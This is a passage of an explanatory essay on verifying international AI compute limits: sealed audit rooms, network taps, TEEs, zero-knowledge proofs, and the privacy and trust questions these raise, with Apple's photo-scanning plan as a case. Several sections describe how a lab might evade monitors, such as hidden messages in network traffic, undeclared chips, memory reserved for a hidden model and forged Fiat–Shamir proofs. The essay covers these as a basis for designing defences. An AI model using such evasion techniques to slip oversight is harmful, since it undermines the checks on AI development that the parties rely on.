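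A referee can settle a disagreement between two computers about a long calculation without repeating all of it. *Verde* (2025), a protocol for disputes about machine-learning programs, narrows the disagreement to one training or inference step and then to one operation within that step. Two parties could find the first false step among 100,000 in 17 rounds by comparing commitments to the model's state halfway through the disputed stretch, then halfway through what remains, and so on. The referee computes only the disputed operation, which shows which answer is wrong but not why.

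### Telling errors from cheating

An audit in the sealed room can fail in three ways, and Cankaya treats them differently:

- If the lab can't produce the data, or the data doesn't match the hash, the lab has failed the challenge. There is no rounding in a hash, and it was the lab's job to keep the data.
- If the data matches but the rerun gives a different output, the lab may have lied about the job, or there may have been a technical fault. The parties investigate.
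- If the three groups of computers disagree with one another, the room releases nothing and the parties investigate the room.

The hard case is a rerun that doesn't match, but the verifier can at least check whether there are too many mismatches for faulty chips to explain. At the rates of silent chip error given earlier, a site with 10,000 chips would have between 2 and 24 errors a day. Suppose each error spoils one job, the site does a million jobs a day, and the verifier audits 1,000 of them. Even at the higher rate, the verifier would find an innocent mismatch only about once every six weeks. Several in one week would point to cheating or a fault in the audit system, and the verifier could then look for a pattern. Random errors should be scattered over many chips and kinds of work, while cheating might recur in one kind of job.

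This reasoning works only if the verifier has measured the normal error rate beforehand, under conditions the lab didn't control. A lab that knew the tolerated rate could also try to stay just below it. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on the steps of an investigation, but doesn't specify them.

### Why re-execution comes before proofs

Cankaya's tentative plan A is the sealed room, and his plan B is zero-knowledge proofs. In both, the verifier picks random samples from records the lab has already committed to, so the taps and commitments would stay the same if the parties switched plans.

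Speed is one reason for the order. zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, on a chip that could run the pass itself in less than a second. But sampling makes such slow proofs more practical. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips, or 0.05 per cent of a fleet of 200,000, could produce about 10,800 of these proofs a day. If every proof were valid, a verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the day's inference broke the rules.

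The more serious obstacle is that zkLLM works in whole numbers, so its result can differ slightly from what the chips actually sent down the cable. To match the hashes from the tap, a proof would have to reproduce the chips' rounding, and doing so efficiently is an open problem. Most proof systems also reveal the model's architecture. Another advantage of a sealed room is that it can run any program, including an AI that checks the lab's outputs for signs of forbidden use. If investigators learn of a new trick years later, they can write software to check old records for it.

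With a proof, the lab's secrets never touch a machine that belongs to the verifier, so the sealed room, its guards and its strict limits on leakage become unnecessary. Cankaya says that proofs should replace the room if they become good enough, and proofs of inference are improving fast. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published in November, describes FlashProve, a new system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from it. Alessandro Chiesa, one of the inventors of Zerocash, co-wrote the paper. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify agreements on the pace of AI development. The order of Cankaya's plans could therefore reverse for inference within a few years, but proofs of training remain much further behind.

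### The Glass Perimeter and the problem of training

A simplified account of Cankaya's design calls it the "Glass Perimeter" because the boundary between the two sides is made of glass. The account compares the taps to the inspectors whom the United States stationed outside a Russian missile factory for two decades. Those inspectors watched what came out of the gate and didn't need to see the production line. They could X-ray any container large enough to hold a banned missile, and Russian inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah.

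The comparison works well for inference, where the request and the answer both pass the tap. The sealed room needs only the model, the request and the recorded settings to repeat the job. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and a text of 2,048 tokens, repeating it takes about 1.7×10^15 FLOP, or four seconds on one chip at the speed assumed earlier, although reproducing the original rounding would add to this.

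Training has no such gate, because thousands of chips exchange corrections to the weights at every step and long stretches of work can pass before anything leaves the cluster. According to the Glass Perimeter's own description, an audit under typical conditions could mean handing over the whole data centre and rerunning the work from the last saved checkpoint.

One of the 100,000 training steps in the earlier Llama example takes as many operations as 230,000 of those inference requests, so a sealed room with 100 chips would need more than two and a half hours to repeat it. That would be tolerable if the lab had saved the weights just before that step. If the lab saved them only every 1,000 steps, reaching a step near the end of an interval would take almost four months. Saving the weights at every step would avoid this delay but would take about 81,000 terabytes of storage, not counting the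 extra data needed to resume training.

The taps are also harder to install for training than for inference. For inference, a monitored unit can be as small as a few hundred chips, because one copy of a model fits inside it. For training, the verifier must either treat the entire cluster as one unit or tap the very fast links between the chips. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the cables between racks miss the faster traffic within each rack. Because recording all of that traffic would be expensive, he suggests sampling it at random so that the lab can't predict which link the verifier is watching.

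Some newer training methods might make audits easier. In these methods, separate groups of chips work independently for many steps before combining their results, so an auditor could repeat one group's work from its saved weights and its share of the data. The idea is speculative and would suit only labs that train this way. The same methods also make it easier to spread a secret run over many sites.

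For these reasons, much of the field now wants to verify inference first. According to Lui, the AI 2040 plan recommends starting with a rule that monitored chips may only run approved models, and adding verified training later. Cankaya's design fits that order. He also doubts that a limit on total training FLOP would be enough to prevent secret AI development, and wants evidence about every job. If he is right, a verifier would need most of this equipment whatever the agreement said about FLOP. However, a compute limit that allows training up to a threshold depends on verifying training, which is the hardest part of the design.

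### How the four compare

| | Readiness in late 2026 | Cost | Use with existing chips | What the parties must inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEEs | In commercial use, but not secure against the owner of the building | Low for chips that already have them | Only chips with the feature | Program code, chip design and the maker's handling of keys |
| Guarantee processors | A design, with six to ten years estimated for special chips | New hardware for every AI chip | Weaker firmware versions only | The processor's design and manufacture, and the enclosure |
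| Neutral data centre | A proposal | One guarded site and secure transport | Yes | The building and all its computers |
| Cankaya's design | A working draft with some parts tested | Target below 10 per cent of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1 per cent | Yes | Glass parts, cabling, enclosures and guards |

The cost target in the last row is Cankaya's design requirement, not a measurement. He also wants installation to take weeks or months. That looks optimistic, because the system needs taps, shielding and a guarded room at every large data centre, and basic questions such as how to power the sealed room are still open.

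The choice of approach depends on who is checking whom. A government that oversees companies on its own territory could start with TEEs, since it can send inspectors to look for devices on the wires and prosecute anyone who installs them. Two rival states would have more reason to pay for Cankaya's separate computers. They may also prefer a sealed room in each data centre to a single neutral site. Cankaya notes that with a room at every site, the data never has to travel, but each additional room is another place where it could leak.

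The approaches can also work together. A TEE could be one of several checks inside a sealed room, so an attacker would have to defeat all of them at once. None of the four approaches covers a chip that the lab has kept out of the system.

### What has been built

Most of the working equipment comes from other fields. Stock exchanges already use devices that copy and time-stamp their network traffic, and Deutsche Börse has 60 of them in Frankfurt. However, these devices don't hash traffic under the scrutiny of two hostile states, and Cankaya knows of no commercial product that hashes at the necessary speed with circuits simple enough for this purpose. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* specifies such a device in detail and estimates how much storage it would need, but the design has not yet undergone engineering tests.

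Researchers at Rice University built NetWarden, an active warden that removes hidden messages from the headers and timing of network traffic. They claimed it was the first practical one to work at high speed. It runs on a programmable switch, which an attacker could reprogram, and nobody has yet built a version with fixed circuits. TrustGuard, a Princeton project, made a prototype of a small "sentry" that checks another processor's work before letting any output leave. The sentry's design takes only 3,543 lines, short enough for formal verification. That is encouraging for the simple computers in the sealed room, although TrustGuard relies on a single sentry that everyone trusts.

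Some experiments have dealt with AI directly. Kimpson's current sensor, described earlier, detected hidden training from outside the chip. Hausenloy and Li gave an AI agent readings of a chip's power, memory use and temperature, and the agent distinguished training from inference and classified models by size. The engineering company Amodo Design has begun testing *memory wipes*, in which the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and asks for pieces of it from unpredictable positions. A machine that has kept space free for a hidden model can't store all the random data and must fetch some from elsewhere. Local memory responds in about a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching from another server takes one or two microseconds. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a verifier can detect this difference over a data centre's network.

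Interest has grown quickly. The May workshop described in *AViD Workshop 2026* covered confidential computing, re-execution and sensors as well as proofs. In July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. But on 1 December, David (in Somerville) still judged the technical tools not ready to deploy. Cankaya's complete system is still only a design, so no team of attackers has been able to try running undeclared work on a monitored cluster and getting the results out.

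## Whose privacy these methods protect

Researchers who want to verify compute limits with cryptography often say that their methods preserve privacy. The word can mean three things:

- *Personal privacy* is a person's control over what others learn about them, which is roughly what Hughes meant by the power to reveal oneself selectively.
- *Trade secrecy* is a company's control over knowledge that gives it an advantage, such as its model weights and training techniques.
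- *State secrecy* is a government's control over information that could help its enemies, such as a warhead design or the capacity of a military data centre.

People have different reasons for respecting personal privacy, trade secrecy and state secrecy. Personal privacy mostly protects people from more powerful institutions. Trade secrecy protects investment, since few companies would pay for research that rivals could copy immediately. State secrecy can keep a population safe, but officials can also use it to hide mistakes and crimes. An argument for personal privacy therefore doesn't automatically justify corporate or state secrecy.

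The same family of methods protects different parties in different uses:

| Use | Whose information it hides | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Zcash payment | A person's | Everyone who can read the ledger |
| Chat service inside a TEE | A person's | The company that runs the service |
| Warhead inspection | A state's | A rival state |
| Joint total of several labs' compute | Each company's | The other companies |
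| Proof about a training run | A company's or a state's | A regulator or rival |

Proposals for checking training compute mostly protect the privacy of companies and states. A proof about a training run may also hide personal data, because training sets contain text that people wrote about themselves and one another. But the proof hides this data only from the verifier. The lab has already collected the data, and the proof gives those people no say in how the lab uses it.

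This is no reason to reject the proofs, since labs and states won't accept inspection without some confidentiality. Whether ordinary people gain depends on what oversight they would otherwise have had and what else the equipment can do.

### The case for coexistence

In an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), Ammann and Dalrymple, two of flexHEG's designers, argue that current technology forces governments to choose between forgoing oversight of AI, which risks misuse, and overseeing it intrusively, which sacrifices privacy. They want to avoid that choice by letting developers prove particular facts about their models without revealing anything else.

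Ammann and Dalrymple compare this kind of proof to a car's odometer. Before cars had odometers, people were reluctant to buy used cars because they couldn't tell how far the cars had travelled. A developer that could prove its model had passed a safety test would gain trust in a similar way, without handing the model to an auditor. Ammann and Dalrymple think zero-knowledge proofs currently require far too much computation for AI, so they would rely on guarantee processors. They estimate that a three-year programme costing about $30 million could develop the technology enough for industry to take over.

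The comparison with an odometer is weak because an odometer measures only distance, while a guarantee processor can be programmed to check claims nobody has thought of yet. IFP's list of uses also includes blocking unlicensed training above a compute threshold and changing what a chip may do based on its location. These uses control the chip as well as disclose information about it, so whoever writes the rules gains power over the chip's owner, even without seeing the owner's data.

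Gloria Z makes a similar case on behalf of AI users. She worries that some AI safety advocates see the loss of personal privacy as a sad but necessary "freedom tax" and want to ban private AI products. She calls the choice between verifiability and privacy "perhaps a false dichotomy".

Gloria Z's alternative is to check how a service handles prompts instead of collecting them. Suppose a chat service runs inside a TEE, and the approved program runs every prompt through a safety filter. If the filter flags something, the program passes it to a second private system, which decides what to do under its own rules. To enforce an age limit, the service could accept a zero-knowledge proof from an outside identity checker. An auditor would inspect the code and the chip's attestation without reading any conversations. She adds that auditors could use the same procedure to check that a government isn't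 misusing AI for surveillance.

If the hardware were secure enough, this would be better for users than a service whose staff can read their chats. Users would still depend on whoever decides what the filter looks for.

### Structured transparency

In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) make a more general version of the argument. A system has *structured transparency* to the extent that it enforces agreed standards about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with the knowledge. In a secret ballot, for example, the public learns the total but not how any individual voted. Similarly, a bomb-sniffing dog can clear a bag without revealing its contents.

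Ordinary ways of sharing information cause three problems. Someone who receives a copy can do what they like with it (the *copy problem*). Useful facts come attached to others, as when a driving licence shows a barman a name and address along with an age (the *bundling problem*). And an overseer who sees everything becomes one more party who could misuse it (the *recursive oversight problem*). Trask and colleagues divide the solution into five components, which apply to a compute limit as follows:

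| Component | Meaning | In a check on training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | A party can process information without being able to read it | The verifier checks the run without seeing the weights, data or code |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the answer to the inputs | "Within the limit" reveals little about how the lab trains |
| Input verification | The recipient can tell that the inputs came from a trusted source | Network readings tie the record to real chips |
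| Output verification | The recipient can tell that the processing was correct | A proof shows that the FLOP count follows from the record |
| Flow governance | Everyone with a stake has a guarantee that the intended use will continue | Nobody can change the rule without the agreed consent |

Combining input privacy with output verification is the most useful step because it lets an auditor check a calculation without gaining access to the secrets. This largely addresses the recursive oversight problem.

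Flow governance is harder to achieve with mathematics. As Bluemke and colleagues note, a system can have the other four components and still leave open who may modify it. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued* describes systems in which one keyholder controls the information alone, every keyholder has a veto, or a large enough share of keyholders decides by vote. Cryptography can enforce any of these arrangements once people have decided who should hold the keys.

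Trask and colleagues discuss how to enforce an ideal flow of information, but warn that one must always ask "ideal for whom". In their example of misuse, someone trains an algorithm on people's online activity under perfect encryption, then uses the results to manipulate those people, which the encryption does not prevent.

### Who chooses the question

That example leads to a general objection to the case for coexistence:

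1. A private protocol hides everything except the answer to a question.
2. Someone with power chooses the question.
3. The question can be changed.
4. So a private protocol can still serve wide surveillance.

The first premise describes what these protocols are for, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because answers can be combined. A yes-or-no answer about one lab reveals only one bit of information, but asking the same question about each of 100 million users produces a list of names. Suppose an AI company has committed to a record of its users' prompts, and a regulator asks which accounts sought help with making a pathogen. The protocol would work equally well if the regulator asked which accounts had discussed a particular protest, and in both cases it would hide everything else the users had typed.

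The second premise is true of any inspection and may be harmless if whoever chooses the question is accountable, so the argument depends largely on the third. Some equipment makes the question very hard to change. The bubble detectors in the warhead test can compare two objects and do almost nothing else. A sealed audit room, by contrast, can run any program on stored records. That flexibility helps a verifier catch new ways of cheating, but it would also help a government search for a new kind of user.

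A private protocol can serve surveillance, but how likely this is depends on who can change the question, how hard it is to change and whether the people affected would notice.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

Apple's 2021 plan to look for child abuse images is a good test of the argument, because it combined serious cryptography with a question that almost everyone would approve of. The plan relied on a *perceptual hash*, which gives the same string for two copies of a picture even if someone has resized or cropped one of them. Apple (2021) described how the system would work:

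1. Child-safety organisations supply hashes of known abuse images. Apple keeps only the hashes that at least two organisations, under different governments, have submitted. It encrypts this list and puts it on every phone as part of the operating system.
2. When a phone uploads a photo to Apple's iCloud Photos service, it compares the photo's hash with the encrypted list and attaches the result as an encrypted "safety voucher". The phone can't tell whether the photo matched.
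3. Apple's servers can open the matching vouchers only if the account has passed a threshold, initially about 30 matches. Below the threshold they can't even count the matches, because the phone mixes in dummy vouchers.
4. Above the threshold, Apple sees low-resolution copies of the matching photos and nothing from the others. Human reviewers check them before reporting the account.

The comparison in the second step is a form of private set intersection, which cloud companies could also use to find customers they have in common. A version of Shamir's secret sharing enforces the threshold, since each match gives the servers one more share of the key that opens the vouchers.

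Apple chose the threshold to protect innocent users. In a test on 100 million ordinary photos, the hash produced three false matches, but Apple assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. At that rate, a library of 5 million photos would contain five false matches on average. The chance of 30 or more would be about 3 in 100 trillion, below Apple's limit of one in a trillion. This calculation assumes that false matches occur independently and by accident, but within 48 hours of the hash code's publication, people were deliberately making pictures that matched other images. Apple had expected such attacks and planned a second, secret hash to catch them.

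Fourteen security researchers, including the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, published a reply that October, *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They praise Apple for publishing its design but argue that only policy would keep the search from spreading to other material. They point out that Apple could drop its two-government rule under pressure and that governments can collude, and they ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted a list together.

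Users couldn't check the list themselves, because publishing abuse images is a crime. Apple planned to publish a root hash so that users could confirm their phones held the same list as everyone else's. This commitment would have helped show that Apple hadn't singled anyone out, but it wouldn't have shown users what was on the list. Abelson and colleagues add that an attacker could alter an abuse image until its hash matched that of a political photo. The child-safety organisations might then add the hash without knowing what else it would match.

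Apple replied that its reviewers would see that a political photo was not an abuse image, so a government would have to coerce them as well as corrupt the list. Apple also promised to refuse any request to search for other material. Abelson and colleagues doubted that Apple would keep such promises, because it had given way to governments before. It had moved Chinese users' iCloud data to centres under a state-owned company's control, and had removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. They also cited Green Dam, software that China required on new computers from 2009. Its makers advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities.

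Apple postponed the plan within a month of announcing it and confirmed its cancellation in December 2022, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023). At the same time, it announced fully encrypted iCloud backups, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had long demanded. EFF had called the scanning plan a back door to surveillance and censorship. Apple later gave much the same reasons as its critics for dropping the plan. IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023) reports that Erik Neuenschwander, the company's director of user privacy, warned of "bulk surveillance" and of pressure to search other encrypted messages.

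The episode shows that even Apple, which had designed the system, came to accept the third premise. Apple never switched the system on, so the episode doesn't show that governments would have widened the search. Green Dam is better evidence of that, though it came from a government with no independent courts to restrain it.

The dispute continued after Apple dropped the plan. In July 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit against Apple over the alleged circulation of child sexual abuse images on iCloud and said that protecting children was a matter for lawmakers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026). *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court* (Douglas, 2026) reports that West Virginia's suit accusing Apple of sheltering such material will stay in the state's courts.

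A compute limit, unlike Apple's list, is public. Anyone can read "10^26 FLOP" and object if the number changes. But some proposed checks on AI would use secret questions, for example to test whether a model can help build a biological weapon. A lab facing those checks would be in much the same position as Apple's customers, who couldn't see what was on the list.

### When proofs become routine

Institutions can extend a private protocol by changing the question, or by asking the same harmless question more often and of more people. Digital identity schemes make such repeated checks easy because they let someone prove, for instance, that they are over 18 without showing a document.

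The Electronic Frontier Foundation pointed out in *Zero Knowledge Proofs Alone Are Not a Digital ID Solution to Protecting User Privacy* (2025) that a proof can hide a visitor's date of birth but can't stop a website from demanding facts it doesn't need or from asking repeatedly. The website can also record the visitor's internet address while it checks the proof.

In *The limits of cryptographic privacy*, Narula (2025) imagines a future in which people have to prove their creditworthiness to use a ride-hailing app, their health to enter a building and their income to join a dating site. Because the proofs leak no data and software produces them automatically, few people would stop to ask whether they should comply. Narula, who works on these technologies, fears a world in which "constant proving replaces constant disclosure". In such a world, a government could also exclude people by refusing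 them the credential that everyone else uses.

High costs have so far helped protect privacy. Abelson and colleagues note that democracies restrain surveillance partly by making it expensive. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, and police need a warrant for each one. Proofs about training are also expensive, at an estimated $14,000 for one full step of a large run. Researchers are trying to lower that cost, for good reasons, but success would also make it cheaper to question smaller companies, and to do so more often.

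The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway opens *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015) with the claim that cryptography "rearranges power". He contrasts ordinary encryption, which tends to strengthen individuals because anybody can use it, with *identity-based encryption*, in which a central authority issues everyone's secret keys and so could read everyone's messages. Both hide messages from outsiders, but they give power to different people. In a compute agreement, the regulator gains the power to question labs and the labs keep the power to withhold everything else, so the public benefits only if the regulator asks questions that serve the public interest.

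### Three replies

Supporters of compute limits can reply that these rules affect very few organisations. Apple's system could have reached more than a billion devices, whereas California's law covers only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. These developers have lawyers and lobbyists and would notice if a regulator began asking something new. The reply is good as long as the rule covers only large training runs.

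A treaty could also fix what the checking program tests for. The parties could publish the program, commit to its hash, and require every party's signature before anyone changes it. That would be stronger than Apple's promise, because no single party could break it. The parties would probably have to lower the FLOP limit as algorithms improved, so they could allow changes to the limit but not to the kind of test.

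Giving every state a veto doesn't protect citizens from a change that all the states want. Flow governance, as Trask and colleagues define it, requires a guarantee for everyone with a stake in how others use the information. AI users have such a stake but don't take part in the negotiations, so parliaments or courts would have to represent them, for instance by approving any new question about users' data.

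The same tools can hold governments accountable, as Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) showed in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*. American courts often issue electronic surveillance orders in secret and forbid technology companies from telling the affected users. The public therefore can't easily tell how many orders exist or whether investigators obey them.

In the proposed system, judges, investigators and companies publish commitments to what they do at each stage. They prove in zero knowledge that their actions are consistent, for example that a request to a company matches what the judge approved. The courts use MPC to add up statistics without revealing individual cases. Frankle and colleagues built a version that follows the hierarchy of the federal courts and found it efficient enough for the whole court system.

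This shows that secrecy and accountability can coexist when the government is the prover. The method has the same gap in coverage as a proof about a training run, because an official who spies without an order or a company's help leaves no record to commit to. But it suggests a safeguard for AI verification. If verifiers had to publish a commitment to every question they asked about users, and regular totals for each kind of question, the public could at least see when the questions began to change.

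### Prompts in monitored data centres

The argument that compute limits affect only a few firms is weaker once verification covers inference, because inference traffic includes whatever ordinary people type into a chatbot. Many researchers want to start by verifying inference. In the sealed-room design, the taps pass on only hashes, but the lab has to keep the data needed to reproduce the traffic, and computers in the room process a sample of that traffic in readable form.

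If one job in a thousand were audited, someone who sent ten prompts a day would send 3,650 in a year, and the chance that at least one entered the room would be 1 − 0.999^3650, or about 97 per cent. No human would need to read it, and only a verdict would leave the room. Abelson and colleagues regard phone scanning as bulk interception even when a machine does it. They reject the defence that such scanning involves no loss of privacy, which some people would also make of these audits.

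Whether users keep their privacy probably depends on what the room tests. If it checks only that the declared model produces the recorded answer from the prompt, the result reveals nothing about the user. If it also runs a filter for forbidden uses, it is searching people's conversations. Verifying a compute limit requires only the first check, so an agreement could forbid testing content in the room. The parties would then lose one of the room's advantages and have to look for misuse in some other way.

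Storing traffic for audits also conflicts with users' privacy. A lab fails an audit if it can't produce the traffic behind a hash, so it can't let users delete their conversations until the audit period ends. Shortening that period would protect users but leave less traffic to check for investigators who later discover a new trick.

Services that hide prompts from the lab make auditing even harder, because the lab has nothing readable to hand over. Gloria Z suggests rerunning sampled jobs in a matching trusted execution environment that keeps the prompts private. A zero-knowledge proof of inference could go further and show the verifier that an approved model produced the answer, without revealing the prompt or the answer. This would do more for personal privacy than any other use of zero-knowledge proofs in AI verification.

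### People who own powerful chips

Individuals could also come under a compute limit if the threshold fell far enough. MIRI's proposed treaty has a "strict threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Someone at home with a single chip doing 400 trillion operations a second would take 79 years to reach it. If the parties halved the threshold every year to keep up with better algorithms, it would be just under 10^21 FLOP after ten years, and the same chip would reach it in 28 days.

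If small owners were exempt, enough of them could pool their chips for a large training run. Registering them would create a list of private citizens and their addresses. Inspectors might then want to enter homes, which even the police usually can't do without a warrant. Owners could instead send regular zero-knowledge proofs that their chips had stayed within the limit, but Narula fears this kind of routine proving.

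A chip with a built-in guarantee processor could enforce the limit locally and report nothing to anyone. That would be the best option for personal privacy. But Narula's description of a world of automatic proofs, "The information is hidden, but the control remains," would also apply here, because the owner would have bought a machine that enforces somebody else's rules.

The parties could avoid the problem by agreeing never to lower the threshold below a fixed minimum. Individuals would then stay outside the system as long as their chips could not reach that minimum, but so would every model trained below it, however capable such models became.

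## Whether the methods remove trust or move it

Here, to trust something means to rely on it without being able to check it. A shopkeeper who counts a customer's coins doesn't trust the customer about the amount, but she does trust the mint about the metal unless she can test it.

How much trust a method requires depends on who uses it. A country without its own chip factories has to trust a supplier to make a monitoring device that a country with factories could build for itself. Even when a program is published for anyone to read, a minister who can't read code has to trust the people who can.

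### If the proofs were perfect

Suppose zero-knowledge proofs of training cost nothing, and nobody could ever forge one or extract a secret from one. A lab proves that a declared run used less than 10^26 FLOP. The verifier no longer needs to believe anything the lab says about that run, but it still relies on four things that it can't learn from the proof:

- that the lab has declared all its chips
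- that the outside record of the run, such as the readings from the data centre's network, is honest
- that the statement the lab proved is the one the agreement requires
- that someone will punish a breach.

Without a trustworthy outside record, the lab could give a valid proof about a run that never happened. Peigné and colleagues describe two ways to get such a record. In one, the auditor owns a device on the network cables, so the verifier relies on whoever guards and inspects it. In the other, a network card in the lab's own machines signs the record, so the verifier relies on the honesty of the company that made the card. They consider the card weaker against an opponent who can tamper with its software or supply chain, but suggest it for early adopters because it works with existing clusters.

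The statement being proved could also be wrong. For example, the agreement might count recomputed intermediate results while the checking program doesn't. A lab whose recomputation adds a third to its operations could then validly prove a total of 9×10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 1.2×10^26, which is above the usual US threshold. The design by Peigné and colleagues uses one public checking program for every model, so outside experts have a good chance of finding such a mistake.

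The lab would have to trust the verifier too. It would rely on the verifier's network device to send out only hashes, and on the verifier to accept a valid proof without asking for more. It would also rely on its rivals facing the same checks. The public parts of the record would still leak a few facts, such as the number of layers in the model, which can be inferred from the length of the chain of commitments.

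Perfect proofs would still be a large improvement on self-reporting, which relies on the party with the strongest motive to lie.

### Who relies on whom

The five main methods differ in what each side has to take on trust:

| Method | Whom or what the verifier trusts | Whom or what the prover trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The makers or guards of the network device, the reviewers of the checking program, and the mathematics behind soundness | The network device to leak nothing, and the mathematics behind the secrecy |
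| MPC | The other parties to enter true figures | Enough of the other parties not to collude |
| TEE | The chip's maker for its design and keys, and the reviewers of the code | The same maker, and whoever controls the building |
| Sealed audit room | Its own computers, and the guards and inspectors at the site | Its own computers to block an improper message, and the same guards |
| Human inspector | The inspector's skill and honesty, and the host to show the real site | The inspector to keep quiet |

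All five also depend on the verifier knowing about every chip and on someone punishing a breach.

The last row is a useful baseline because states have long relied on human inspectors. Harack points out that all parties can examine a program down to the byte and confirm that it stores and sends only what the job requires. Nobody can confirm that an inspector has forgotten what she saw. But an inspector can notice an unexplained power cable, while a program that checks training records can't.

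The TEE is the only method in the table that requires both sides to trust the same company with both the secret and the result. That may suit a lab and its own government, because either could sue the company. Two rival states would find it harder to agree on a company, and they don't need to if they use the sealed room.

### What a commitment has to assume

The table lists mathematics among the things each side trusts. Damgård and Nielsen's *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols* gives a short argument that no commitment can achieve the ideal of being both binding and hiding against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

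Suppose a lab commits to the number 5 by combining it with a random string and publishing the result, C. Could combining 4 with a different random string produce the same C?

- If no such string exists, a verifier with unlimited computing power can try every string and rule out 4. The commitment is then not perfectly hiding.
- If such a string does exist, a lab with unlimited computing power can find it and open C as 4. The commitment is then not perfectly binding.

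The argument applies to any procedure in which two parties see everything they send each other, so at least one of them must assume that the other can't solve some hard problem.

Secret sharing among several parties can protect both properties without assuming that any mathematical problem is hard to solve. It instead requires trusting that enough of the parties are honest. A noisy communication channel can also protect both properties, but quantum communication alone can't.

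Two parties can choose which property to make unconditional. In a method that Damgård and Nielsen describe, the verifier picks a secret number x and publishes y = x^q, where q is a public number and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large number n. To commit to a single bit, the lab picks a random number r and sends

C = r^q for a 0

C = y × r^q for a 1

The second value equals (x × r)^q. Since r is random, both values look like the qth power of a random number, and no amount of computing can tell them apart, so the commitment is perfectly hiding. But a lab that found x could commit to a 1 using r and later open it as a 0 using x × r. Finding x means breaking RSA, a widely used cipher, which a large quantum computer could do.

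A short commitment to a large training record, such as a Merkle root, can't be perfectly binding, so the verifier has to assume that the lab can't find two files with the same root. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 6.5 trillion bits, while a Merkle root has perhaps 256, so many possible sets of weights must share each root. Perfect binding would require a commitment at least as long as the data.

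The two properties also have to last for different lengths of time. Binding usually has to withstand only the computers that exist during the procedure, as Haitner, Nguyen and colleagues (2007) explain in *Statistically Hiding Commitments and Statistical Zero-Knowledge Arguments from Any One-Way Function*. Once the lab has opened a commitment and the verifier has checked it, a later discovery can't change what the lab did. Hiding has to withstand any computer built while the secret still matters, because a rival can save the commitments and attack them decades later.

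In classic zero-knowledge proofs built from commitments, binding provides soundness and hiding provides zero knowledge. It makes sense to make secrecy unconditional and let soundness depend on a hard problem, because private messages in the training data could embarrass people for the rest of their lives, even if the weights are out of date within a few years.

Long audits complicate this advice. In the sealed-room design, a verifier may ask about old traffic years after the lab committed to it. If the lab commits in 2027 and audits continue until 2035, the commitment has to remain binding against the computers and AI systems of 2035. The verifier could reduce the risk by asking the lab to commit to its old records again with a newer hash function while the old function is still secure.

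Haitner and colleagues also proved that commitments can be unconditionally hiding, apart from a negligible chance of failure, if any *one-way function* exists. A one-way function is a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. Nearly all cryptography needs at least this assumption. But nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every puzzle with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly. People believe that the functions in use are one-way mainly because many able mathematicians have failed to reverse them.

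### Flaws in proof systems

A proof system can fail even when the mathematical problem it relies on remains hard to solve. Some of the most important recent failures involve the *Fiat–Shamir transformation*, a method from 1986 for making a proof non-interactive. The prover generates the verifier's random questions by hashing its own messages, instead of waiting for the verifier to send them.

A small example shows why the prover must not know the question too early. Suppose a prover claims that two hidden pairs of numbers are the same. The verifier picks a random number r, multiplies the second number in each pair by r, adds the first, and compares the results. The pairs (3, 5) and (1, 6) give

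3 + 5r and 1 + 6r

which are equal only when r = 2. If the verifier picks r from a million possible values, the false claim has a one in a million chance of passing. A prover who knows beforehand that r will be 2 can choose these pairs and always pass. Fiat–Shamir is meant to prevent this by calculating r from a hash of the pairs, so that changing the pairs also changes r. (Real systems choose r from a far larger range, or the prover could keep trying new pairs until one worked.)

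In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found a way around this protection for a class of proof systems used in practice. Roughly, the prover makes a false claim about a program that computes the proof system's own hash. The program can then work out the question in advance and adjust its false answer to fit. Replacing the hash function doesn't help, because the attacker can put the new one in the program.

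Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, was less alarmed. He wrote that researchers had known since 1986 of odd cases where Fiat–Shamir fails, and that the new ones were only slightly less odd. But he also thought the result ruled out any general proof that the method is secure. The disagreement is partly about what counts as contrived. The proof systems were ordinary, but the attacker had to construct a peculiar program for them to prove things about.

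*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends the attack to systems that turn a program into a set of equations and then prove that the equations hold. Variants of two well-known systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable if the attacker controls the program and the conversion is flexible enough. Fenzi also proves that a repair restores the soundness of the underlying system. The repaired system calculates its first question from the finished equations instead of from the program that generates them.

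These attacks are relevant to training proofs, though they don't break any particular design. In the design by Peigné and colleagues, the checking program is public and fixed, so a lab couldn't replace it with a malicious one. But the lab writes the secret training specification that the program reads, and reviewers would need to make sure that a malicious specification couldn't be used in the same way.

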